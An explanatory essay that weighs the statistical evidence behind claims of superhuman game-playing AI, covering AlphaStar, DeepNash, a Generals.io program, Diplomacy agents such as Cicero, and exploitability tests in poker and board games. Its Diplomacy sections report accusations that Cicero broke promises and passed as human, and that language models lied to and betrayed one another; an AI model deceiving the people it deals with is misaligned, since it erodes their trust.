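DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, at three stages of training. The earliest version, which had only learned to imitate human games, played 30 games with each of the three races and did better than 84 per cent of ranked players. The next version had trained for 27 days. DeepMind planned 60 games per race but stopped after 50 because the program had lost its anonymity. According to Scientific American, some players had noticed three of its accounts. This version was in the top 0.5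 per cent of ranked players, and its rating was still climbing when the trial ended, so its published rating is probably too low.

The final version had trained for 44 days. It played 30 more games with each race, using several accounts to play more games at once and to avoid recognition. The last two columns of the table show its position among the roughly 90,000 players on the European server who were active enough to have a league placement.

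| Race | Wins in 30 games | 95% interval for win rate | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Players above it, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 65% to 94% | 6,275 | 99.93% | 60 |
| Terran | 18 | 41% to 77% | 6,048 | 99.86% | 130 |
| Zerg | 18 | 41% to 77% | 5,835 | 99.76% | 220 |

The program won 18 of 30 games, and the interval includes 50 per cent. On a ladder, merely breaking even shows that a program is about as good as its opponents, and these opponents were already among the best few hundred players in Europe. The same result against a single champion would have shown very little.

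Battle.net's formula gives a player with rating r the probability Φ((r − q)/568) of beating a player with rating q, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A win rate of 60 per cent corresponds to a lead of 144 points. The ends of the interval, 41 and 77 per cent, correspond to a deficit of 135 points and a lead of 425. If all the Terran opponents had the same rating, it would be about 5,900, and AlphaStar's rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 5,770 to 6,330. Even the lower figure would put it above roughly 99.7 per cent of ranked players. The uncertainty hardly affects the claim that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, but it spans most of the rating gap between a strong Grandmaster and a well-known professional.

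DeepMind calculated the final version's rating itself, because Battle.net's running rating would not have settled over 30 games split among several accounts. It gave the accounts starting ratings based on the earlier version's results, then looked for the rating that made the final version's wins and losses most probable. To check the method, the team applied it to the latest 200 games played by the professional TLO and got 6,334, compared with Battle.net's average of 6,336 for him. The method works for a human with 200 games, and the calculation is just as correct with 30, but the result is much less precise.

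The starting ratings also affected whom AlphaStar met. The matchmaker chose opponents suited to a weaker version of the program, and the Protoss agent's 25 wins imply that its opponents were on average about 550 points below it. Its rating of 6,275 therefore comes mostly from beating players well below that level. It might have done as well against players at 6,300, but it played few games against them.

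DeepMind announced that AlphaStar "was ranked above 99.8% of active players on Battle.net". The paper is more exact about who these players were, and the figure is fair as an average over the three races. But with 90,000 players on one continent's server, it still leaves 180 people above the program. TLO had a higher rating than all three agents, and he was not the best player in the world. Battle.net's formula gives him an expected win rate of 54 per cent against the Protoss agent and 81 per cent against the Zerg agent. AlphaStar was a very strong player under conditions that a professional had approved as fair, but nothing in the trial suggests that it was superhuman.

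### DeepNash's third place

DeepNash played on Gravon for two weeks in April 2022 and won 42 of 50 ranked games (84 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 71 to 93 per cent). It ranked third on the 2022 table with a rating of 1799, behind players rated 1868 and 1831, and third on the all-time table with a rating of 1778, behind players rated 1876 and 1823.

DeepNash could win 84 per cent of its 50 games and still rank third on Gravon because its opponents were not all as strong as the two people above it. Gravon uses the Kleier system, which, like Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If its scale is about the same as Elo's, a score of 84 per cent puts DeepNash 288 points above its opponents, whose average rating would have been about 1510. The leader of the 2022 table would have been expected to score 89 per cent against the same opponents, and DeepNash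 would have been expected to score only 40 per cent against that leader.

This calculation also shows how uncertain third place is. The ends of the interval, 71 and 93 per cent, correspond to leads of about 155 and 445 points. With the same opponents, DeepNash's true rating could have been anywhere from about 1670 to about 1950, and 1950 would have put it clearly first. Fifty games were enough to show that it was among Gravon's strong players, but too few to rank it within that group.

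Perolat and colleagues left three matches out of DeepNash's rating, two because an earlier version of the program had played them and one because a human error had made it run out of time. These are good reasons, and three games could not have changed the overall conclusion, but three losses would have mattered to a rating based on 50 games. It would have been better to publish the rating both with and without these games.

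The short trial also gave opponents little chance to find weaknesses. The team knew of one possible weakness. Its trained network gave terrible moves a small probability, so an opponent who knew this could make harmless waiting moves until the program blundered. The team filtered out unlikely moves to prevent this. It also had co-author Vincent de Boer look for faults in successive versions. His work was useful, but it helped repair the program before the trial and didn't test the finished version against a rival trying to exploit it.

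### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

The Generals.io trial was much larger. In this game, two players expand their territory on a grid, most of which they cannot see, and try to capture each other's general. A move takes half a second for both sides, so the program cannot give more orders than a human. Between 8 April and 8 June 2026, the program played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts and won 946, or 82.5 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

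Results against human opponents of different strength help to explain that average:

| Human opponents | Won–lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stars or more | 110–48 | 70% |
| 90 to 99 | 263–67 | 80% |
| 80 to 89 | 198–37 | 84% |
| Below 80 | 306–40 | 88% |

Even the strongest group of players lost more than two-thirds of its games against the program. The program's win rate rose slowly as its opponents got weaker, though, and was 88 per cent against players below 80 stars. Chance probably plays a part, since either side may find the hidden general by luck, so this result is less disappointing than it would be in chess.

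In the ten weekly tables that the program topped, it led the best non-bot player by 2.65 to 20.43 stars. But the site does not publish the uncertainty in its star ratings, and it rates each of a player's accounts separately. Straka and colleagues therefore collected all 173,776 ranked games that 14,616 players played during the trial, combined the accounts they knew belonged to the same person, and recalculated everyone's rating from a common starting point.

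The researchers rated the players with several versions of both Elo and OpenSkill, and the program came first every time. To see how much this depended on luck, they drew 62 days at random from the 62-day trial, allowing repeats. They then recalculated the ratings from those days' games, in order, and checked whether the program was still first. They repeated this 20,000 times for each Elo setting.

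| K | Recent games that a rating mostly reflects | Program's rating | Lead over next player | Program not first, all players | Program not first, players with at least 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2,002 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 20 | 2,128 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 10 | 2,305 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The same games gave the program three ratings that differ by up to 300 points, so an Elo rating means little on its own. The program's lead hardly changed, but the chance that another player would overtake it did, because a high K makes ratings fluctuate more. With thousands of players on the ladder, one will usually be on a good run. At K = 20, the strongest rival in 43 per cent of the random samples had played between 50 and 100 games.

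Straka and colleagues prefer K = 10, which the international chess federation uses for established players rated at least 2400. It suits a program whose skill stayed fixed over more than a thousand games, but it is less fair to the humans. Everyone started at 1500, and with K = 10 a win adds at most 10 points, so even a brilliant player could not have climbed far enough in 60 games to challenge the program's rating. The 0.3 per cent figure is therefore too favourable to the program, while the 25 per cent figure mostly reflects noise in ratings that depend on about ten games. A figure between the two seems reasonable.

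They write that the program was the strongest player with over 95 per cent confidence in five of six settings. This holds only when the comparison is limited to the 571 players with at least 100 games. With all players included, the result for K = 20 misses that threshold, and they say that they chose such limits after seeing the data. OpenSkill gave the program a 97.7 to 99.3 per cent chance of being the best of the 571. When they assumed that a player's rating becomes less certain during a break, as the site's own rules suggest, this fell to between 65 and 72 per cent. The program still ranked first, but some of its rivals had not played for a while, so their current strength was uncertain.

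Direct games against the best humans avoid all these choices. The program's 189–67 record against Mithraaaa is convincing on its own, but its 32–18 record against shimatetsu is statistically significant only because of games played after the two-month trial. The program led 25–17 during the trial, and an equal player would do at least that well 14 per cent of the time. It then won seven of eight games in September.

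*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026), an account of the project, reports that these two opponents knew they were playing a bot, although the ladder's matchmaker had arranged the games as usual. It is less clear what the other players knew. One of the program's accounts had an ordinary username, Average Joe, but the other was called L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which looks like a computer file name and must have made some people suspicious. The trial was therefore only partly anonymous.

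A superhuman claim is stronger if opponents can study the program's play and come back with a plan. The two best humans could do this because every game on the site is public, but AlphaStar's opponents could not. Mithraaaa played the program 249 times during the trial, which was more than a fifth of its games. The results do not show that Mithraaaa learned a reliable way to win. Mithraaaa won 26 per cent of the games during the trial and two of the seven played afterwards.

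The program's lead on the ladder did not last as long. Straka had already published the simulator and the program, and other people began to build on them. By the time he wrote his account, the program had dropped to second place.

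## Judging play among seven players in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has no test of skill as simple as that of a two-player game, where a program that wins well over half its games against an opponent is the better player. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, whose promises are not binding. All seven then submit their orders, which take effect simultaneously. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended region normally fails unless another unit supports it. That unit often has to belong to another player, so players need allies even though only one of them can win.

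### What a score means at a table of seven

Most games end with no outright winner, and the testers divide the credit. In the tests of Meta's programs, a player who finished with Cᵢ supply centres usually received a share of

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

Suppose the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42 per cent, and the player with 2 centres scores under 2 per cent. Another common system splits the credit equally among the six survivors, giving each 17 per cent, so a program that plays for one system can look weak under the other.

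The seven players' shares always add up to 100 per cent, so the average is one seventh, or about 14.3 per cent. If a program averages a share s, its opponents average (1 − s)/6. A program that averages 25 per cent therefore has twice its opponents' average. This ratio can be calculated from the program's share alone, so a report that gives both is stating the same result in two ways.

A high average score also depends on who else is playing. A player next to a beginner can grow at the beginner's expense, an advantage that an equally good player between two experts lacks. As with Pluribus at six-player poker, beating the average opponent does not show that a player can beat the best one.

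Opponents who recognise the program are a bigger problem in Diplomacy than in a two-player game, because they can combine against it. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment without negotiation in which several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. They often failed because they could see only its moves. If they had succeeded, the program's score would have reflected their attitude to programs as well as its skill.

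### Diplodocus and the game without negotiation

Researchers first built programs that played at a high level in no-press Diplomacy, a version in which players send no messages and can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked. Methods that work for two players can fail in this game when there are seven. DORA, an earlier Meta program, learned entirely by self-play and searched for an equilibrium on each turn. It was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it played the seven-player game badly with anyone except copies of itself.

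*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that there can be countless workable conventions for cooperating, and humans use only a few of them. Copies of a program that learn together may settle on conventions humans don't use. For instance, a program that learned language by talking only to itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

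Their program Diplodocus stays closer to human habits. It assumes that each player tries to maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from human play),

where the distance is measured from a network trained to imitate about 46,000 online games. A large λ describes someone who plays much as people usually do, and a small one describes someone who mainly pursues the best result. Diplodocus predicts the other players with a range of values for λ, then chooses its own moves with a small one.

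The researchers tested four programs: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against imitations of human players. Each program played 50 games against six humans. Sixty-two people took part, from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included a program but not which player it was. The researchers paid them by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion. The table shows the four programs and two of the humans, ranked among the 43 participants with at least five games.

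| Participant | Games | Average score, with standard error | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 152 | 3 |
| Human with 57 games | 57 | 22% ± 3 | 136 | 5 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | −20 | 32 |

DORA scored about an equal share in the seven-player game, which made it roughly an average participant, although its training had made it better than humans at the two-player game.

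#### Fitting ratings to seven players

The ratings come from an extension of Elo. If player i has rating rᵢ and the country that i controls has an advantage bᵢ, the expected share of the score is

10^((rᵢ + bᵢ)/400) / Σⱼ 10^((rⱼ + bⱼ)/400),

where the sum runs over all seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues looked for the ratings and country advantages that together best explained the 200 games. They also assumed beforehand that ratings cluster around zero, which keeps someone with a few lucky games from getting an enormous rating.

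The correction for countries matters because a program that happened to draw France often would otherwise look better than it was. France was rated at +59 points and England at −43, so among seven equally skilled players, France would be expected to score about 20 per cent and England 11 per cent.

The formula can also convert these scores to their two-player equivalents. A program that averages 27 per cent against six equal opponents is rated about 139 points above them, and the same lead would give it 69 per cent in a two-player game.

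Results vary widely from game to game. A standard error of 4 points after 50 games implies a standard deviation of about 28 points for one game. Diplodocus-High finished 2 points ahead of the highest-rated human, far less than the uncertainty in either average. Even if one participant were truly 5 points better than another, each would need to play about 500 games for a two-sided test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a significant difference.

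Bakhtin and colleagues claim that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level within this pool, but say the results do not conclusively show that it outperforms the best humans. That reading is fair, and more modest than the word "Mastering" in their title. They also disclose that the contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. This affected every player in those games, so it probably doesn't explain the ranking.

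Three expert players also judged the programs, each studying seven games by each program without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but one called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". They had seen different games, and seven games may be too few for even an expert to judge a player.

### Cicero in an anonymous league

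Cicero plays the full game, with negotiation in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in December 2022, describe how it works:

1. It predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It plans its own orders, and picks orders for the player it is talking to that would suit it and that this player might plausibly accept.
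3. A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, writes a message that fits the plan.
4. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

It updates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the turn ends.

According to Brown and colleagues, a set of 16 classifiers trained to filter out nonsense rejected 53 per cent of the messages they checked in live games. The check against the plan rejected 19 per cent of generated messages. The result therefore reflects the performance of the whole system and is weak evidence of how the language model would have done by itself. Some mistakes still got through the filters, including messages that contradicted earlier ones.

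Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in a league on the website webDiplomacy. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, so its six opponents in each game averaged 12.4 per cent. If Cicero's results varied from game to game as much as those of Diplodocus, its average has a standard error of about 4.5 points. That puts it 2.6 standard errors above an equal share of 14.3 per cent, which is good evidence that Cicero was better than its average opponent. Its true average against these people could have been anywhere from about 17 to 35 per cent.

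#### What "top 10%" means

According to the paper, Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Brown and colleagues list every player's average and number of games, so readers can recalculate the rank using a different minimum number of games.

| Minimum number of games | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
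| 1 | 83 | 10 | 12% |
| 2 | 46 | 4 | 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 19 | 2 | 11% |

Requiring a minimum number of games is sensible, because six of the nine people above Cicero had played only once, and a player can score 49 per cent in one good game. The researchers' choice of minimum also made little difference, since Cicero was in roughly the top tenth whichever one they used.

The one regular player above Cicero averaged 35 per cent over 11 games, all of which included Cicero. That lead of 9 points is about as large as its standard error, and the best of 18 regular players has probably had some luck. The league therefore does not show that this person was better than Cicero, but it also gives no reason to think that Cicero was better than the best humans. The researchers claimed only "strong human-level performance", which fits the evidence.

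Cicero also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league. Players could enter up to six games, and their best three counted. This rule favours people who play often, and only six participants played five or more games, so the win adds little evidence beyond Cicero's overall average.

#### Five-minute turns and hidden identity

Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and humans had to divide their attention among six conversations. Cicero ran each conversation on a separate machine and could write to all six players at once, although each message took it 10 to 30 seconds. The format may therefore have given it an advantage in the number of messages it could send. Bakhtin and colleagues also suspect that time pressure helped it pass as human, because people had little time to think about odd messages and sometimes made similar mistakes themselves.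 They expect longer negotiations to be harder for a program, so the claim of human-level play is best read as a claim about fast Diplomacy.

The website discloses in general terms that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that a program was in their game. Usernames were hidden during play. Afterwards the researchers informed all the players, gave them contact details, and asked permission before publishing their conversations. No in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game, but it went no further. The league results therefore show how strong Cicero was against people who treated it as a person, but not how it would do against people who knew it was a program.

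### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero with people who had been told beforehand that they would face a program. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. In each of 24 games, two to four people played and Cicero controlled the remaining countries. Turns lasted ten minutes. Before each round of negotiation, the humans entered their planned orders so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed their minds.

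Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which the paper cites as a strong sign of "super-human strategy". But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally strong. With equal players, 20 or more wins would happen only about one time in a hundred, so Cicero was probably better than these opponents, though by less than the 20 wins suggest. The copies may also have worked well together, since each predicted the others with the same model.

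For all seven countries, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than humans playing the same country. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). The human averages cover everyone who took part, including some top players, so they support a claim about the group rather than about its best members.

#### Persuasion

Humans and Cicero both tried to change another player's orders in about 8 per cent of their messages. Humans persuaded other humans in 21 per cent of these attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in 11 per cent. If Cicero was less persuasive than the people it beat, better planning is the natural explanation for its wins.

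Wongkamjan and colleagues found further support in 180 games played entirely by copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate. They used ordinary language in a third of the games, exchanged only information about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

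However, copies of Cicero may not respond to messages as people do. Brown and colleagues had already met this problem when they tested Cicero against six programs that imitated human players. The programs had learned that friendly players exchange many messages, so they became friendlier when Cicero sent more, however poor the messages were. Cicero scored 14 per cent when it sent no messages, 32 per cent normally, 36 per cent with its nonsense filters switched off, and 50 per cent when it sent about four times as many messages as usual. The gap between the first two scores may therefore overstate how much talking helps against people.

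Conversation seems to have helped Cicero coordinate in the anonymous league. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before anyone spoke. The orders it gave produced 2.6 successfully coordinated support moves per game, compared with 2.1 for the earlier orders and 3.5 for human players.

Strategy probably explains most of Cicero's success, but the experiments do not show how much its messages added. The most direct test would be to enter Cicero in an anonymous league both with and without its ability to write sensible messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a few more games against humans in which Cicero could discuss only moves.

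#### What changed when people knew

Knowing about the program affected how people treated it. By their own account, humans lied in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2 per cent of their messages to one another. They suspected that 14 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for human messages. This distrust may partly explain why Cicero persuaded so few of them, so its low success rate may not apply to the league, where nobody was on guard.

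It is less certain how well players could tell which opponents were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of programs a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and they conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably. But about two-thirds of each human's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score treats Cicero as the target, a player who accused everyone would have scored about 0.8. The rise could mean that players learned to recognise the program, or that they became more willing to accuse.

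#### Honesty

The paper in *Science* describes Cicero as largely honest. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, accuses it of making promises it never intended to keep. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Cicero was built to write messages that matched its plan at the time, but it could change the plan a minute later without telling anyone. Its partner would then see a broken promise even if the message was accurate when sent.

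Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. By this measure, Cicero broke commitments to humans in 0.8 per cent of its messages, and humans broke them to one another in 1.5 per cent. The method misses betrayed alliances, and about half of the cases it flagged were false alarms, so it cannot establish whether Cicero betrays humans less often than they betray one another.

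Cicero's league result is valid whether or not the program was honest, because deception is legal in Diplomacy and the score counts only supply centres. Honesty would matter to the claim that a program can do well by being a trustworthy partner, but Cicero's score alone is not evidence for that claim.

### Language models at the table

Since 2025, researchers have used Diplomacy to compare general-purpose language models, mostly by having programs play one another. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) covered 16 models and gave selected ones 20 games each as France against identical opponents. This setup makes the comparison between models fair, but France is one of the best countries, so an equal share is the wrong baseline. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) used games with only two to five players and counted the centres and regions each held at the end. In Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game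 of Diplomacy* (2025), the most successful models lied to and betrayed the others.

*DipLLM* (2025) is closer to the earlier research. It describes a language model trained specifically to play Diplomacy without negotiation. The model averaged 23 per cent in games where a single opposing program controlled the other six countries. One of these programs was a version of Cicero with its search switched off. The standard error was 0.1 points, far smaller than in any test with people, because programs can play thousands of games.

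As with AlphaStar's internal ratings, that precision does not support a claim about humans, and none of these tests includes reported results against strong human players. The tests also use different scores and numbers of players, so their results cannot be compared directly with Cicero's 25.8 per cent. A direct comparison would require a language model to play in a league like Cicero's, where 40 games would be enough to tell a player of Cicero's standard from an average one.

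## Searching for a strategy that beats the program

In two-player zero-sum games, which do not include Diplomacy, a tester can measure a program's exploitability, the amount that a best response to it wins beyond the value of the game. This measure does not depend on who has played the program. A computer can calculate it exactly in small games. In large ones, researchers have to search for a strong opponent, and the amount that opponent wins beyond the value of the game is only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

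### The worst case as a number

Let v be the value of the game and u(x, y) the program's average result when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y. The exploitability of x is then

v − min_y u(x, y).

The y that gives the minimum is the best response. In the MIT News article *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, Samuel Sokota, one of the makers of Ataraxos, describes it as an opponent who doesn't know your poker hand but knows how you would play any hand.

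Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. An opponent has three moves to consider:

| Opponent's move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response. Mixing moves cannot do better, because a mixture's result is an average of the three figures. The game's value is zero, so the player's exploitability is a quarter of a point per game.

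Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, with a win worth one point and a loss costing one. Against people who choose scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, this player gains an average of a sixteenth of a point per game. A million such games would measure that gain very precisely, but they wouldn't reveal that the player loses an average of a quarter of a point per game to anyone who always plays paper.

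Many games favour one seat, so researchers usually average over both. If the program plays x₁ when it moves first and x₂ when it moves second, and u is the first player's result, its exploitability is

[max_y u(y, x₂) − min_y u(x₁, y)] / 2.

The value of the game cancels out of this formula, so researchers can measure a program's exploitability without solving the game.

In a game such as poker, a computer finds the best response by working backwards. At the opponent's last decisions, it uses the program's known probabilities to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, then picks the action with the highest average result. It repeats this for each earlier decision back to the deal, which is difficult because there are so many decisions.

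### Limit hold'em and the lifetime of play

Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Researchers long thought this was too many for an exact calculation, until a faster technique appeared in 2011. Researchers at the University of Alberta then built Cepheus, a program that comes very close to equilibrium, and announced it in 2015. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The finished strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

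Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal so small a flaw. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the best response. That comes to about 61 million hands. One hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so the standard error of the lifetime average is

5,000/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.64 mbb/game.

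The imaginary player's average winnings would have to be 1.64 standard errors above zero, or about 1.05 mbb/game, to be statistically significant at the usual level. The player's true edge is only 0.986 mbb/game. Michael Bowling told the University of Alberta (2015) that even this player could not be certain of really winning.

The threshold slightly favors the program. The perfect opponent's edge is so close to it that the result would be significant in almost half of such lifetimes. But no human could play the best response for even one evening, so the flaw doesn't matter in practice.

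Cepheus also gave researchers a way to compare match results with exact exploitability. They had it play a million deals, each of them twice with the seats reversed, against each of several older programs:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus, mbb/game | Exploitability, mbb/game |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 23 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
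| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, yet a best response would have won 235 mbb/game from it, almost five times what professionals call a sizable edge. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessor had, but was much more exploitable. Cepheus won little from any of these programs because an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Even a match against a nearly perfect player is therefore a poor way to measure how much a program could lose in the worst case.

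### Local best response

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so nobody can work backwards through all of them. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called local best response. It needs access to the program's probabilities, and it plays each hand as follows:

1. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
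2. Each time the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. It estimates what each of its own possible actions would win, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, or folds if no estimate is above zero.

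Suppose that the pot holds P chips, calling costs c, and the search considers raising by a. If the program would fold with probability f, and the search would win with probability w against the hands that do not fold, the estimate is

f × P + (1 − f) × [w(P + a) − (1 − w)(c + a)].

For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and the search has a weak hand that would win 40 per cent of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold half its hands, and the search wins only 30 per cent of the time against the other half, betting is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 big blinds, so the search bluffs.

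Since local best response plays legal poker, it cannot win more on average than the true best response, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The table gives its winnings in mbb/game against four programs. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The results for DeepStack come from Moravčík and colleagues.

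| What the search could do | Slumbot | Act1 | "Full Cards" | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fold or call | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
| Also bet the pot or all its chips, in the last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, in the second round only | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |

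The competition's three best programs had finished within 24 mbb/game of one another. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, but local best response won thousands of mbb/game from the other two, Slumbot and Act1, and from two older versions of Hyperborean. All four would have lost less to it by folding every hand, which loses 750 mbb/game. Much of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical, a shortcut that made the game small enough to solve. Act1 had lost to Slumbot in the competition but was less exploitable by this measure.

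"Full Cards" was an experimental program that did not group hands together but had learned only a few bet sizes. If the researchers had stopped after the first two rows, they would have seen their search lose 536 mbb/game and might have thought the program very safe. Yet an exact best response restricted to those same bets would have won 90. When the search could use bet sizes the program had not learned, it won 2,403 against the same program.

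Giving the search more bet sizes doesn't always help. Against Slumbot, it won only 763 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, because it bet too early and Slumbot folded hands that would have lost more later.

DeepStack, which had beaten a group of professionals, also beat local best response in every setting. This is better evidence than the early results for "Full Cards", since the tests included the unfamiliar bets that had revealed that program's weaknesses. But Moravčík and colleagues say only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search. They also proved that DeepStack's exploitability is limited if its value estimates are accurate and it calculates for long enough. The proof does not cover the version that played humans, because it considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

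### Training an opponent

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced these with learning in *Approximate Exploitability*. A program whose strategy never changes is part of the environment for its opponent, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train against it. Their opponent combines a neural network with a search that has access to the program's probabilities, and learns from the results of its games.

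Researchers first tested the trained opponent where the true exploitability was known. In two toy games, it found between 86 and almost 100 per cent of that amount. In hold'em with a few bet sizes, it found 99 per cent against a player who acts at random, while local best response found 65 per cent. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found only 69 per cent and local best response found 99 per cent. Neither method is reliably stronger, so a careful tester would use both and report the larger figure.

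The team also attacked its own versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by self-play. In chess, the trained opponent beat an early version but failed against all versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game by chance and so had no wins to learn from. The program it failed to beat was still far from perfect. It could defeat Stockfish, a standard and freely available chess engine, at level 5 but not at any higher level.

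In Go, the trained opponent learned to win almost every time. It relied on a scoring rule used by computers that counts stones humans would remove as dead. The opponent needed more training when AlphaZero examined more positions before each move.

The amount of training needed to find a win is useful information because it can separate programs that have the same exploitability. In chess, a program that loses to one obscure sequence of moves can be as exploitable as one that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. A tester who reports a failed search should therefore say how much computing it used, what information about the program it used, and whether the same method had found flaws elsewhere. The attacks on AlphaZero used 68 specialised processors for a day.

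A falling score for the trained opponent is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained opponents won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the method used to train the opponents may also have been too weak to find the subtler flaws that remained.

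### What exact measurement can reach now

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made it practical to measure exploitability exactly in several games much larger than the usual toy games. Their study, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026 and covers Liar's Dice and four games on a three-by-three board in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, the usual test game. The calculation takes their software roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

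These games are far smaller than limit hold'em, where the exact calculation relied on special features of poker. The main advance is that researchers can now check a training method repeatedly, instead of inferring its quality from matches between programs. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods over 7,000 training runs. General-purpose methods, which adjust a strategy in small steps towards whatever wins, did at least as well as those designed for games with hidden information. One specialised method builds its strategy out of repeated best responses. In the board games, its typical run had an exploitability close to 1, which means a best response won nearly every game against it.

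Even the better methods were still quite exploitable. After ten million steps, one of the best had an exploitability of about 0.14 in one board game and 0.20 in another. If there are no draws, 0.20 means that an opponent can win 60 per cent of the games. Algorithms that store a separate entry for every situation reached 0.001 or below in the same two games, but they only work in games small enough for every situation to be listed.

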